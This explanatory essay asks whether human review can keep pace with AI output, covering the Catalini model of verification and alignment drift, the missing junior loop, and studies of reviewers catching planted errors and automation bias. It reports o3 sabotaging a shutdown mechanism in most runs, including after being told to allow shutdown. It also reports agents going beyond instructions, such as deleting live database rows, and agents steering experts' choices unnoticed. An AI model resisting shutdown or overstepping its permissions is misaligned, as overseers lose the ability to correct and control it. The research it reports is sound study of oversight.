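A backlog doesn't always mean that reviewers have fallen behind. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the reported flaws.

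A maintainer who receives such a report must first confirm that the flaw is real, which is a check on the AI's output. They must then write a fix, make sure it breaks nothing else, and release it. Sometimes they must also decide, for example, whether to remove an unsafe feature that customers depend on. The ledger's totals don't show at which step the 4,866 reports are stuck, and some may be recent.

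The difference affects which remedy would work. Suppose a team can confirm 40 reported flaws a week but repair only 10. If a new tool doubles how fast it can confirm them, the team still repairs 10 a week and has a longer list of confirmed flaws. To repair more, the team needs more programmers or AI that writes reliable repairs. If the team could confirm only 10 a week and repair 40, the same tool would double the number of repairs.

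The harm also differs. Leaving an existing flaw unfixed after AI finds it keeps users exposed but adds no new flaw, whereas a company that releases unchecked AI-written code may add one. The ledger is therefore strong evidence that AI can find problems faster than people fix them, but much weaker evidence that unchecked AI output is doing harm.

More machine activity doesn't always mean more review work for people. After the Bun rewrite, the team set up software that tests parts of the program around the clock with unusual inputs and passes any bug it finds to Claude, which writes a fix. By July 2026, the software had run those parts 100 billion times, but this produced only about 15 proposed fixes for people to review, because the automatic tests discarded runs that worked correctly.

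Reviewers of AI research may lack the evidence to check it even when they have time. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI systems that carry out scientific work, mostly in computing. Of the 24 working systems, 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or records of runs needed to reproduce a result. Developers reported a method of checking whether a finding was new for only 38% of the systems. The sample is small, and the people who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty checks than about what the developers had published.

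A reviewer may be able to run the code in a paper from one of these systems but still be unable to tell whether the reported result was typical or the best of a hundred attempts. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't solve that. The system's developers would have to keep and publish a record of every attempt, which is easy to do while the system runs and may be impossible afterwards.

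## Why do some economists call human review unstable?

Catalini, Hui and Wu expect AI output to grow and the supply of capable reviewers to shrink. Their long working paper, *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, is about artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI able to do most of the intellectual work people do. Its argument centers on a small model that a reader can work through by hand.

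### Which tasks can people afford to check?

The model places every task in the economy on a line from 0 to 1, in order of how hard it is to automate. Having AI do task i costs

i / K

where K is computing power combined with the knowledge AI can draw on. Firms use AI for a task when this cost is below w, the wage they would otherwise pay. AI therefore does every task up to w·K and, once K is large enough, all of them.

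Verifying task i costs

w · t(i) / S

Here t(i) is the feedback latency, the time until the real result shows whether the output was good. S is the stock of human experience, which lets an expert judge an output without waiting for the result. People verify a task's output only if this cost is below B, the most anyone will pay for the check.

Feedback latency is an odd measure of what a check costs, because a lawyer may read a contract in an hour even if a dispute over it doesn't arise for ten years. Catalini and colleagues reply that whoever approves the contract stays responsible for it throughout, and that this responsibility has to be paid for. That is reasonable if the reviewer guarantees the result, but it overstates the cost of a reviewer who only looks for mistakes. The overstatement is largest for long-term work, which is the hardest to verify according to the model.

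Comparing the two costs with w and B gives four zones:

- In the safe industrial zone, AI does the work cheaply and people can afford to check it. A short program that either runs or crashes is an example.
- In the runaway risk zone, AI does the work cheaply but checking costs too much. AI can write a ten-year investment plan in minutes, and it may take years to find out that the plan was bad.
- In the human artisan zone, people do the work and can check it. Few robots can repair a pipe cheaply, but anyone can see whether the leak has stopped.
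- In the pure tacit zone, the work is hard both to automate and to check, like leading a company through a crisis of a kind nobody has met before.

The verifiable share is the size of the safe industrial zone. The measurability gap is the share of tasks AI can do cheaply enough minus the share people can afford to verify.

Suppose w = 1, B = 0.5 and t(i) = i, so tasks that are harder to automate also take longer to show results. K then doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, while S falls from 1 to 0.8.

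| Share of all tasks | K = 0.4, S = 1 | K = 0.8, S = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do cheaply enough | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| People can afford to verify | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Measurability gap | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Safe industrial zone | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Runaway risk zone | 0 | 0.4 |
| Human artisan zone | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pure tacit zone | 0.5 | 0.2 |

At first people can check everything AI does, but later they can check only half of it. Computing power accounts for most of the change. If experience had stayed at 1, AI would still do 0.3 of all tasks unchecked. The loss of experience adds another 0.1.

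The gap can also fail to show the danger at all. Suppose instead that the tasks easiest to automate take longest to show results, so that t(i) = 1 − i. With K = 0.4 and S = 1, AI does the easiest 0.4 of tasks and people can verify only the hardest half. Nobody can check anything AI does, yet the gap is −0.1. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the runaway risk zone is what matters, but they use the gap in their formula for how AI behaves when people don't check it.

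### The missing junior loop

Experience falls in the model because AI takes away the work that builds it. People gain experience from hands-on work and from deliberate practice, both measured as shares of their time, and a fraction d of their experience fades each year. Experience therefore settles at

S* = (work + practice) / d

If d is 0.1 and people spend a tenth of their time on such work, S* is 1. If AI then takes over a fifth of that work and nobody practises more, S* falls to 0.8, as in the example. Experience declines slowly, taking about seven years to get halfway to its new level.

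Catalini and colleagues use the term "missing junior loop" for the loss of routine work that trains future experts. Juniors learn which details matter by drafting routine contracts or fixing small bugs next to an expert. A firm that gives this work to AI saves money now, but later has fewer people who can tell a good contract from one that only looks good.

The result depends on the assumption that time spent reviewing adds nothing to experience. In this model, a junior lawyer who spends all day finding errors in AI-written contracts learns nothing from it. If reviewing taught people as much as doing the work, and they moved from automated work into review, experience would not fall. Reviewing probably teaches people something, but less than doing the work, and the paper gives no estimate of how much.

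*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes what a career built on review might look like. In its example, a call-centre worker starts by answering calls, moves on to difficult calls that others escalate, then evaluates quality, designs AI conversations and finally supervises operations. AI output replaces ordinary calls as the material workers practise on. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay for such careers or hire fewer juniors and hope to find senior judgement elsewhere.

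*The Capability Transfer* (2026), which presents another formal model, gives less reason to expect juniors to learn from easy work. Once AI does the routine tasks, the remaining tasks are the hardest in the firm, and only these still turn juniors into experts. Juniors must do them without help and answer for the results, and the firm must accept worse work in the meantime. Firms used to get cheap labour from trainees, but on this account training them would mean lower quality that customers can see.

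### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

Young people's employment has fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) reviews the main studies. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones after late 2022. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate work rather than to assist with it. Catalini and colleagues cite this as direct evidence of the missing junior loop.

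Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied the résumés of about 65 million American workers. At firms that had advertised for staff to introduce generative AI, junior employment fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023. The decline came mostly from slower hiring rather than more dismissals, and senior employment showed no break in trend.

However, AI may not be the cause. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. When they included both factors, the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero, while the effect of remote work remained. A firm might, for instance, hire fewer beginners because they are hard to train over video calls. That would also leave fewer reviewers later, but slowing the use of AI wouldn't prevent that.

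Gan's own results give the argument little support so far. Gan scored 19,265 task descriptions by how much each involves producing something rather than judging whether it is right. White-collar occupations that involve more production have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, with no break in that pattern after 2022. A separate test showed no effect on employment among people of entry-level age, but its data could not show hiring, where the other studies found the change.

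Interviews give a clearer account of how AI could cause the decline. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports interviews with senior software engineers, who said that AI lets them do work they would once have handed to juniors. One, who had let many junior engineers go, saw no measurable loss of productivity and asked what a junior could do better than a 100,000-won subscription to Claude. The interviews also include the remark that juniors' work and what they learn from it had hardly changed. Interviews can show that some managers reason as the model predicts, but not how many do.

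It is also too early to see a shortage of reviewers. In Gan's model, hiring fewer juniors doesn't reduce the number of seniors until the juniors who weren't hired would have become senior. After that, if 3.3% of seniors leave each year (Gan's illustrative rate), their number takes about 21 years to fall halfway to its new level. Even if AI caused the whole fall in hiring since 2022, its effect on the supply of experts would come mostly in the 2030s and later. Gan calls this part of the argument untested.

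Pressure on existing reviewers should show up sooner. Gan looked at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where the number of reviews has kept pace with submissions at about four per paper since 2021. But the reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers report less confidence in them, so they may be reading papers less closely.

### What happens to work nobody checks?

Catalini and colleagues expect AI to drift away from what people want when people don't correct it. They measure alignment, τ, from 0 to 1. Human effort raises it and the measurability gap lowers it:

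change in τ = (1 − τ)·T − τ·η·gap

T is the share of human time spent steering and checking AI, and η is how quickly unchecked AI drifts. A negative gap counts as zero. Alignment settles at

τ* = T / (T + η·gap)

In the example, the gap has grown to 0.4. If η is 1, τ* is 0.2 when people spend a tenth of their time on oversight and about 0.56 when they spend half.

The harm comes from work that is both unchecked and misaligned. Half of AI's work in the example is unchecked, so such work makes up 40% of everything AI does when T is 0.1, and 22% when T is 0.5. Catalini and colleagues call this work a "Trojan Horse" externality because it looks like useful output, but people other than the firm that deployed the AI bear much of the harm. One of their examples is a tutoring system that keeps students happy by giving them the answers. Its satisfaction scores rise while the students learn less.

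A system's alignment at deployment does not affect its final alignment. With T at 0.1, even a perfectly aligned system's alignment falls to 0.2. Someone who believes developers can build AI that stays aligned without supervision would say that η is close to zero, and the paper has no estimate of η to counter this. An earlier, fuller version of the equation includes the alignment that AI picks up from human-made data, and this alignment grows with the amount of data. The core model omits this term and counts inherited alignment only as a starting point.

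The paper does cite tests in which AI models misbehaved. In one, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When its instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the mechanism in 7 of 100. Such tests are good evidence that a capable model can work against the people in charge of it, but they do not measure whether alignment declines as unchecked work grows, which the equation assumes.

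### Corrections that train the next model

Reviewers may also help automate their own work. A lawyer who corrects an AI's draft contract produces an example that developers can use to train a better model. In the economic model, review raises K, so AI can do more tasks. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. Experts as a group might do better to keep their corrections to themselves, but each expert knows that if they refuse, a competitor will sell much the same knowledge.

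This mechanism is not part of the core model, which takes the growth of K as given. A record of past mistakes helps train the AI, but it also helps the next reviewer know where to look. Catalini and colleagues advise firms to collect such records because they make checking cheaper. If the lawyer's corrections lower the cost of verification faster than they lower the cost of automation, the gap narrows.

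Firms can also use AI to do the checking, which gets cheaper as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues think this creates false confidence, because a checker built like the system it checks will share its blind spots. To represent this, they multiply η by a penalty "much greater than 1". They assume this penalty rather than estimate it, although researchers can measure how often different models make the same mistakes.

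Whether AI checking raises or lowers alignment depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose AI checkers shrink the gap in the example from 0.4 to 0.04, with T at 0.1. If the penalty is 5, alignment rises from 0.2 to 0.33. If it is 10, alignment stays at 0.2, and if it is 20, alignment falls to 0.11. AI checking is harmful only when the penalty exceeds the factor by which it shrinks the gap, so a penalty above 1 is not enough.

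### In what sense is human review unstable?

The model is stable in the mathematical sense, meaning that it returns to its resting point after a disturbance. Catalini and colleagues prove that experience always settles at S*, wherever it starts, as long as work, practice and the fading rate stay the same. Alignment likewise settles at τ* if oversight and the gap stay the same.

The economists call an arrangement "dynamically unstable" when its resting point gets worse as computing power, K, grows. Each increase in K moves more work to AI, which lowers S*, and a lower S* makes checking more expensive. That comes close to making human review transient. The paper's conclusion goes further and calls the human in the loop "a transient state whose half-life shortens with every model generation". But the core model contains no half-life for human review and no generations of AI, and the path of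 K is set outside the model.

The decline also has a limit, because AI cannot do more than all of the tasks. In the example, people could verify every task if S were 2. With d at 0.1, keeping S at 2 would require everybody to spend a fifth of their time practicing, even after AI had taken over all the hands-on work. That is a lot of time, but the amount wouldn't grow, so review could last. If experience faded six times as fast, keeping S at 2 would take more time than people have. The model therefore allows both lasting and temporary review, depending on numbers that the paper doesn't estimate. Some tasks may also have results so distant that no realistic amount of experience would make them practical to check.

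The model also takes the wage and the verification budget as given, and both strongly affect the results. If widespread automation lowered the wage in the example from 1 to 0.8, people would be cheaper to employ for both doing and checking the work, and the share of tasks that AI does unchecked would fall from 0.4 to 0.14. If expert reviewers' wages rose instead, the problem would get worse, but the core model can't represent this because it has only one wage for everyone.

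In an extension of the model, experts' pay rises with experience faster than their speed does. Verification then costs more as experience (S) rises, so losing experience would make checks cheaper, which is the opposite of what the missing junior loop requires. The conflict arises because S means one expert's skill in the extension but society's total experience elsewhere. A consistent model would need separate variables for the two.

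The core model's single, fixed budget B has a similar weakness, since a check is worth more when the stakes are higher. If the stakes rise with feedback latency, the budget should rise too, and fewer long tasks would end up in the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues accept in their extensions that firms have a reason to spend more on verification as they use more AI, provided they have to pay for failures.

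Catalini and colleagues may also build part of their conclusion into their definition of verification. Once people can measure whether an output is right, as with an automatic software test, that check counts as execution. In the Bun rewrite, the 60,000 tests would count as execution, and only what the engineer judged personally would count as human verification. Verification then remains slow and dependent on people partly because the definition excludes each check that machines learn to do. The remaining human judgement may still be scarce, but that would not mean that checking as a whole is scarce.

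Gan's model avoids this by including a separate term for machine checks. Suppose machines can check 20% of outputs and people have time for half of the rest. Together they check 60%. If volume doubles and the number of people stays the same, the total falls to 40%. If machines can check everything, volume makes no difference. The dispute then depends on how much of the checking machines can do, which researchers can measure in each field. Machines can check much more of the work of a software team with good tests than of a court deciding asylum claims.

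### What have critics said?

The best-known criticism is about how the authors wrote the paper. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed it in *Import AI 447*, a newsletter on AI research, as a serious attempt to think about an economy run mostly by machines, but asked whether parts of it were "theory slop". Clark thought the economic theory read like AI-generated text and seemed to be there "for the performance of theory", but added that there was no real way to know. The authors thank ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with the manuscript, and say that they supplied the intent and the verification themselves.

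The core model's algebra is correct, and its results follow from its assumptions, regardless of who or what drafted the equations. Clark's complaint is a stronger objection to the paper's confidence than to its math. Most of the paper's pessimism comes from a few modeling choices, such as the assumption that reviewing teaches nothing. A reader could also accept the worry about junior staff without any of the formulas.

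thinkingaides, in *Theory Slop*, a blog post drafted with AI's help, objects that AI as capable as the paper expects would not need people to check it. This runs together ability and trustworthiness. A very capable agent can pursue the wrong goal, and a client may need to check a brilliant lawyer's work because the lawyer has other interests. The objection succeeds only if greater ability also brings alignment. thinkingaides also points out that doctors, lawyers and engineers who approve bad work can lose their licences, so skipping review is not always in their interest. Catalini and colleagues largely agree, since they expect firms to keep paying for experts in fields such as medicine and finance, where failure is expensive for whoever is responsible. The argument is then strongest for work without licences or clear liability, which includes most programming.

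### What do the authors think would prevent the decline?

Catalini and colleagues name three remedies: observability, accelerated mastery and graceful degradation. They do not propose slowing AI down, and Catalini told Murray that calls to restrict AI to assisting human workers were unlikely to hold against competitive pressure. He told Farsight, a magazine about the future, that the alternative was "a verification infrastructure project". Catalini and colleagues also ask firms to expand their use of AI only as fast as they can verify its work, and ask governments to make firms liable for failures, which would raise B.

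Observability means tools that turn an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly, so the expert can spot problems before the final result. These tools lower t. In the example, halving feedback latency would double the share of tasks people can verify from 0.4 to 0.8, enough to cover everything AI does at that point. Doubling the budget would have the same effect.

The authors particularly emphasize cryptographic records of which model did the work, what data it used and who approved it. Nobody can secretly alter these records. The authors also recommend blockchains and digital currencies for this purpose. Catalini founded MIT's Cryptoeconomics Lab and helped create the digital currency Diem, so the remedy comes from his own field. Such records would help a reviewer reconstruct what an agent did, but the reviewer would still have to check whether its conclusions were right,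 which is usually the expensive part.

Accelerated mastery means replacing lost apprenticeships with simulated practice, much as pilots train in flight simulators. AI could invent unusual legal disputes or equipment failures and coach juniors through them. At K = 0.8 in the example, people would need to raise S from 0.8 to 1.6 to verify everything AI does, which means doubling their total time in work and practice. The core model treats an hour of practice as equal to an hour of real work, although a fuller version gives less credit for less realistic practice. Catalini and colleagues also admit that simulation can bring people up to the frontier of knowledge but not beyond it, because AI could do any task that people know how to simulate perfectly. Simulated training therefore helps least with the hardest judgements.

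Because some work will go unchecked, the authors also want AI that fails safely, which they call graceful degradation. For example, an agent that pays a company's bills would hold an unusual payment if nobody was free to approve it. Failing safely lowers η in the model. In the numerical example, when people spend a tenth of their time on oversight, cutting η from 1 to 0.25 raises alignment from 0.2 to 0.5, although AI still does 40% of all tasks unchecked.

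## Do reviewers catch the errors put in front of them?

The invoice example assumed a reviewer who catches 80% of errors. Researchers measure the actual rate by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. The results range from about 5% to more than 90%, depending on what they reviewed and how rare the errors were.

### One dangerous command among many

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people answer Claude Code's permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran.

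The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, which now handles these approvals by default, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers would have added very little to the classifier. They refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943. If the testers had caught these commands as often as they caught dangerous commands in general, they would have refused about 16. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for anyone to recognise.

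Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for this loss of attention among people who approve many requests in a row.

In everyday use, people refuse about 3% of permission prompts. Someone who refused 3% of prompts at random would catch about 3% of the dangerous ones. A detection rate of 5% is barely better, although the comparison is rough because everyday users and paid testers are different people. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Testers who click without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so those who saw the dangerous command late may have been less careful from the start.

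The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no stake in the code, and programmers may read more closely when their own database is at risk. But people often try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default.

Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the study can't show whether every tester would catch about one in seven such commands or whether one tester in seven reads every prompt carefully. If a few people catch most of the dangerous commands, a company could catch many more by choosing the right reviewers. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so nobody can calculate how much work their false alarms would disrupt.

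Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for a closer look. An AI model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

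This comparison covers real work, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier caused the difference. Anthropic did not assign users to a mode at random, so the users who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the software flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, that mode would look safer even if serious harm were equally common in both.

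Willison (2026), on *Simon Willison's Weblog*, accepted that people tire of confirming actions, but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that the classifier stops attackers who hide instructions in the material an agent reads. The tester study needs independent confirmation too, ideally with programmers working on their own code.

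Many actions get no human review. Anthropic reports that, by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users approved 97% of the prompts they did see. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe.

Even a check that offers very little protection can be worth its cost. At the invoice reviewer's rate of $60 an hour, two seconds cost about 3 cents. With a detection rate of 13.6% and no false alarms, a two-second check saves money if the expected loss from an unreviewed action is above about 25 cents. But if all the harmful commands do equal damage, 86% of the harm still gets through.

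### Reading the record of an agent's work

People who check finished work have more evidence than a single command, and usually more time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of how well they use that evidence, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Participants used Magentic-UI, a program whose AI agent browses the web and records its steps and screenshots.

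In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could correct it along the way. Ordering a pizza went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, and collecting tuna recipes went wrong in five of ten. Asked how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, the agent gave a wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts. In six of those attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got to the right answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

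The second study tested three ways to summarise what the agent had done. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, so easier questions may explain part of the gap.

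Participants who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable, which helps explain the flowchart's poor result. A flowchart might show that an agent opened the right website and looked for a price, and both steps would look sensible even if the agent then copied the wrong number.

The third study compared the original display with an improved checklist. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each display, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. Half the answers were wrong.

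| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants therefore worked faster and felt surer of their mistakes, but the difference in accuracy was too small to mean much. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy improved only because they wrongly rejected two correct answers with the original display and none with the new one.

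The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based it on the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. They suspect that accuracy was similar with both displays because many participants did the task themselves in the browser. Several participants said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so the detection rate of 54% may be higher than it would be in everyday use.

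### When the AI answers first

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion faces a different problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it by giving 27 radiologists 50 breast X-rays to rate on a standard scale. Each X-ray had a rating beside it that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

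| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The figures don't show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because the comparison is with right suggestions, which may have raised accuracy above what the radiologists could achieve alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the results can't be applied directly to practice because the AI system was simulated.

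In a later experiment, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool marking suspicious areas. For cancers that the tool missed, the median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers also fixed their eyes on points in those images slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time. These changes are small compared with the fall in detection, so readers may often have looked at the right place and dismissed what they saw.

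AI advice can improve accuracy overall even when it causes automation bias. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, recorded their answers before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. On those figures, the feedback helps on balance if the AI is right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the threshold is about 42%. Answering first may have reduced participants' bias, but the study differs from the mammography experiments in too many ways to be sure.

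People can also defer to an AI without realising how much. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts. The analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four choices about method, each with two defensible options, and then recommend whether to expand the programme or end it.

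One choice analysts faced in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) was whether to measure farms' output per hectare or per unit of operating cost. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it half the time by chance, so its preference in effect determined about 72% of these choices.

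The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller and less certain effect, about 17 percentage points. But the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82% of recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Someone who reviews only an agent's final recommendation may therefore be reviewing it after the agent has settled most of it.

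When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. An employer who asks staff how much they relied on AI may therefore get misleading answers, even if they answer honestly.

The trial showed that an expert can't be relied on to cancel out an agent's bias. It did not measure missed errors, because both options were reasonable and following the agent was not a mistake. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The late registration weakens the plan's protection against choosing an analysis to suit the data, but it is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

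### Errors that rarely appear

Reviewers miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if no AI is involved. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people in a mock baggage-screening task by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) missed about four times as large a share of targets when 1% of the images contained a target as when half did.

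In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same effect among experts at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. The miss rate was 30% in the clinic and 12% in the session, according to HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The cancers were the same, so harder cases can't explain the difference, but the session may have differed from clinical work in other ways, such as how rushed the radiologists were.

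The effect can be much stronger for particular kinds of error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer of AI-written code may likewise see bugs every day and still miss a kind of security flaw that turns up once a year.

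People who nearly always answer "nothing there" may miss rare targets partly because they can get into the habit of answering before they have finished looking. They also seem to concentrate on the targets they meet most often. This makes sense when time is short and all mistakes are equally serious, but in cancer screening or security the rarest target may be the most important. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and notes that it also occurs among airport security staff and drivers looking for hazards.

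The Claude Code study can't separate approval fatigue from the prevalence effect, because its testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, since a break may help a tired reviewer, but a rested reviewer who has learned to expect harmless commands may still miss the next dangerous one. If rarity is the main cause, improving the AI could also make its remaining errors harder to catch.

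### When does adding a person beat the AI alone?

A reviewer who catches errors can still make results worse by overruling correct answers. Suppose an AI is right a share a of the time. A reviewer corrects a share q of its wrong answers and replaces a share r of its right answers with wrong ones. The reviewer improves accuracy if

(1 − a)·q > a·r

In the final Magentic-UI study, participants with the original display rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers and 2 of 24 right ones. If they had replaced each wrong answer they rejected with a right one, and each right answer they rejected with a wrong one, they would have raised the accuracy of any agent that was right less than about 87% of the time and lowered the accuracy of a better one. This is why the same reviewer can help a weak AI and harm a strong one, although the exact threshold means little because it depends on just two mistaken rejections.

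The first mammography experiment gives a similar result. Someone who copied every suggestion for the 40 test images would have been right 70% of the time. If the averages in the table apply to those images, inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time, moderately experienced ones 64% and very experienced ones 71%, so only the very experienced group did at least as well as someone copying the suggestions.

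Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), whose meta-analysis Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite, combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, though not necessarily worse than the person alone. Pairs tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. The experiments predate the widespread use of AI agents, so their average is weak evidence of how often people now add something. The pattern still makes sense, because to gain from working together, people must recognise when the AI is wrong, which is difficult if they are worse at the task.

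Later studies of web-using agents, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also review, found that people and agents together did better than agents alone. These agents often failed without help, and people could redirect them partway through a task. The Claude Code study is closer to the opposite case, where the AI is much better at the job and the person catches only six additional errors.

The result also depends on whether the tester can overrule the classifier. If either could block a command, adding the tester could only increase the number of dangerous commands stopped, though it would also cause delay and false alarms. If the tester could overrule the classifier, 800 commands that the classifier had blocked would have gone ahead. Requiring a person to make every final decision can make a system less safe, even though it appears to give people more control.

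### What do people review well?

People seem to pay more attention when they review an agent's plan for a whole task than when they review repeated requests to run individual commands. In Claude Code, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. These rates don't measure how many errors users catch, because someone may reject a sound plan after changing their mind about what they want.

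People also know what they asked for. In March 2026, Anthropic tested an earlier version of its classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A user who reads the prompt can tell immediately whether they agreed to that. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

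Sometimes the reviewer's preferences determine what counts as a correct answer. The aquarium in the first Magentic-UI study charged different prices on different days. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. Another AI checking the answer could not determine which price each participant wanted without asking them.

Skilled people can also reject false alarms. In the experiment with the commercial mammography tool, readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, compared with 21% of the same cases without it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers responded when AI wrongly marked blood vessels in the brain. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 such readings unremarkable both with and without the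 AI. Among inexperienced readers, the number fell from 19 without the AI to 7 with it.

When an AI marks an image, the reviewer can see where to look, but nothing points to a cancer that the AI has missed. Nothing marks an agent's omissions either. In the recipe task, the agent usually went wrong because it did not scroll to the website's list of appetisers, so its record contained no faulty recipe for a reviewer to spot. One participant in a later study complained that people could check only the path the agent had taken, not the other sources it might have used. Finding what an agent left out often requires a reviewer to redo part of the task, which uses up the time the agent was supposed to save.

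## Does a more reliable AI make human review easier or harder to sustain?

A more reliable AI leaves fewer errors for reviewers to miss. But reviewers get less reward for looking carefully and less practice at the work, so they may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. Experiments on breast screening and baggage checks have shown that people miss a larger share of targets when those targets are rare. Pay that doesn't reward careful review and a loss of skill could make this worse, and both depend largely on employers.

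### Paying people to look for rare errors

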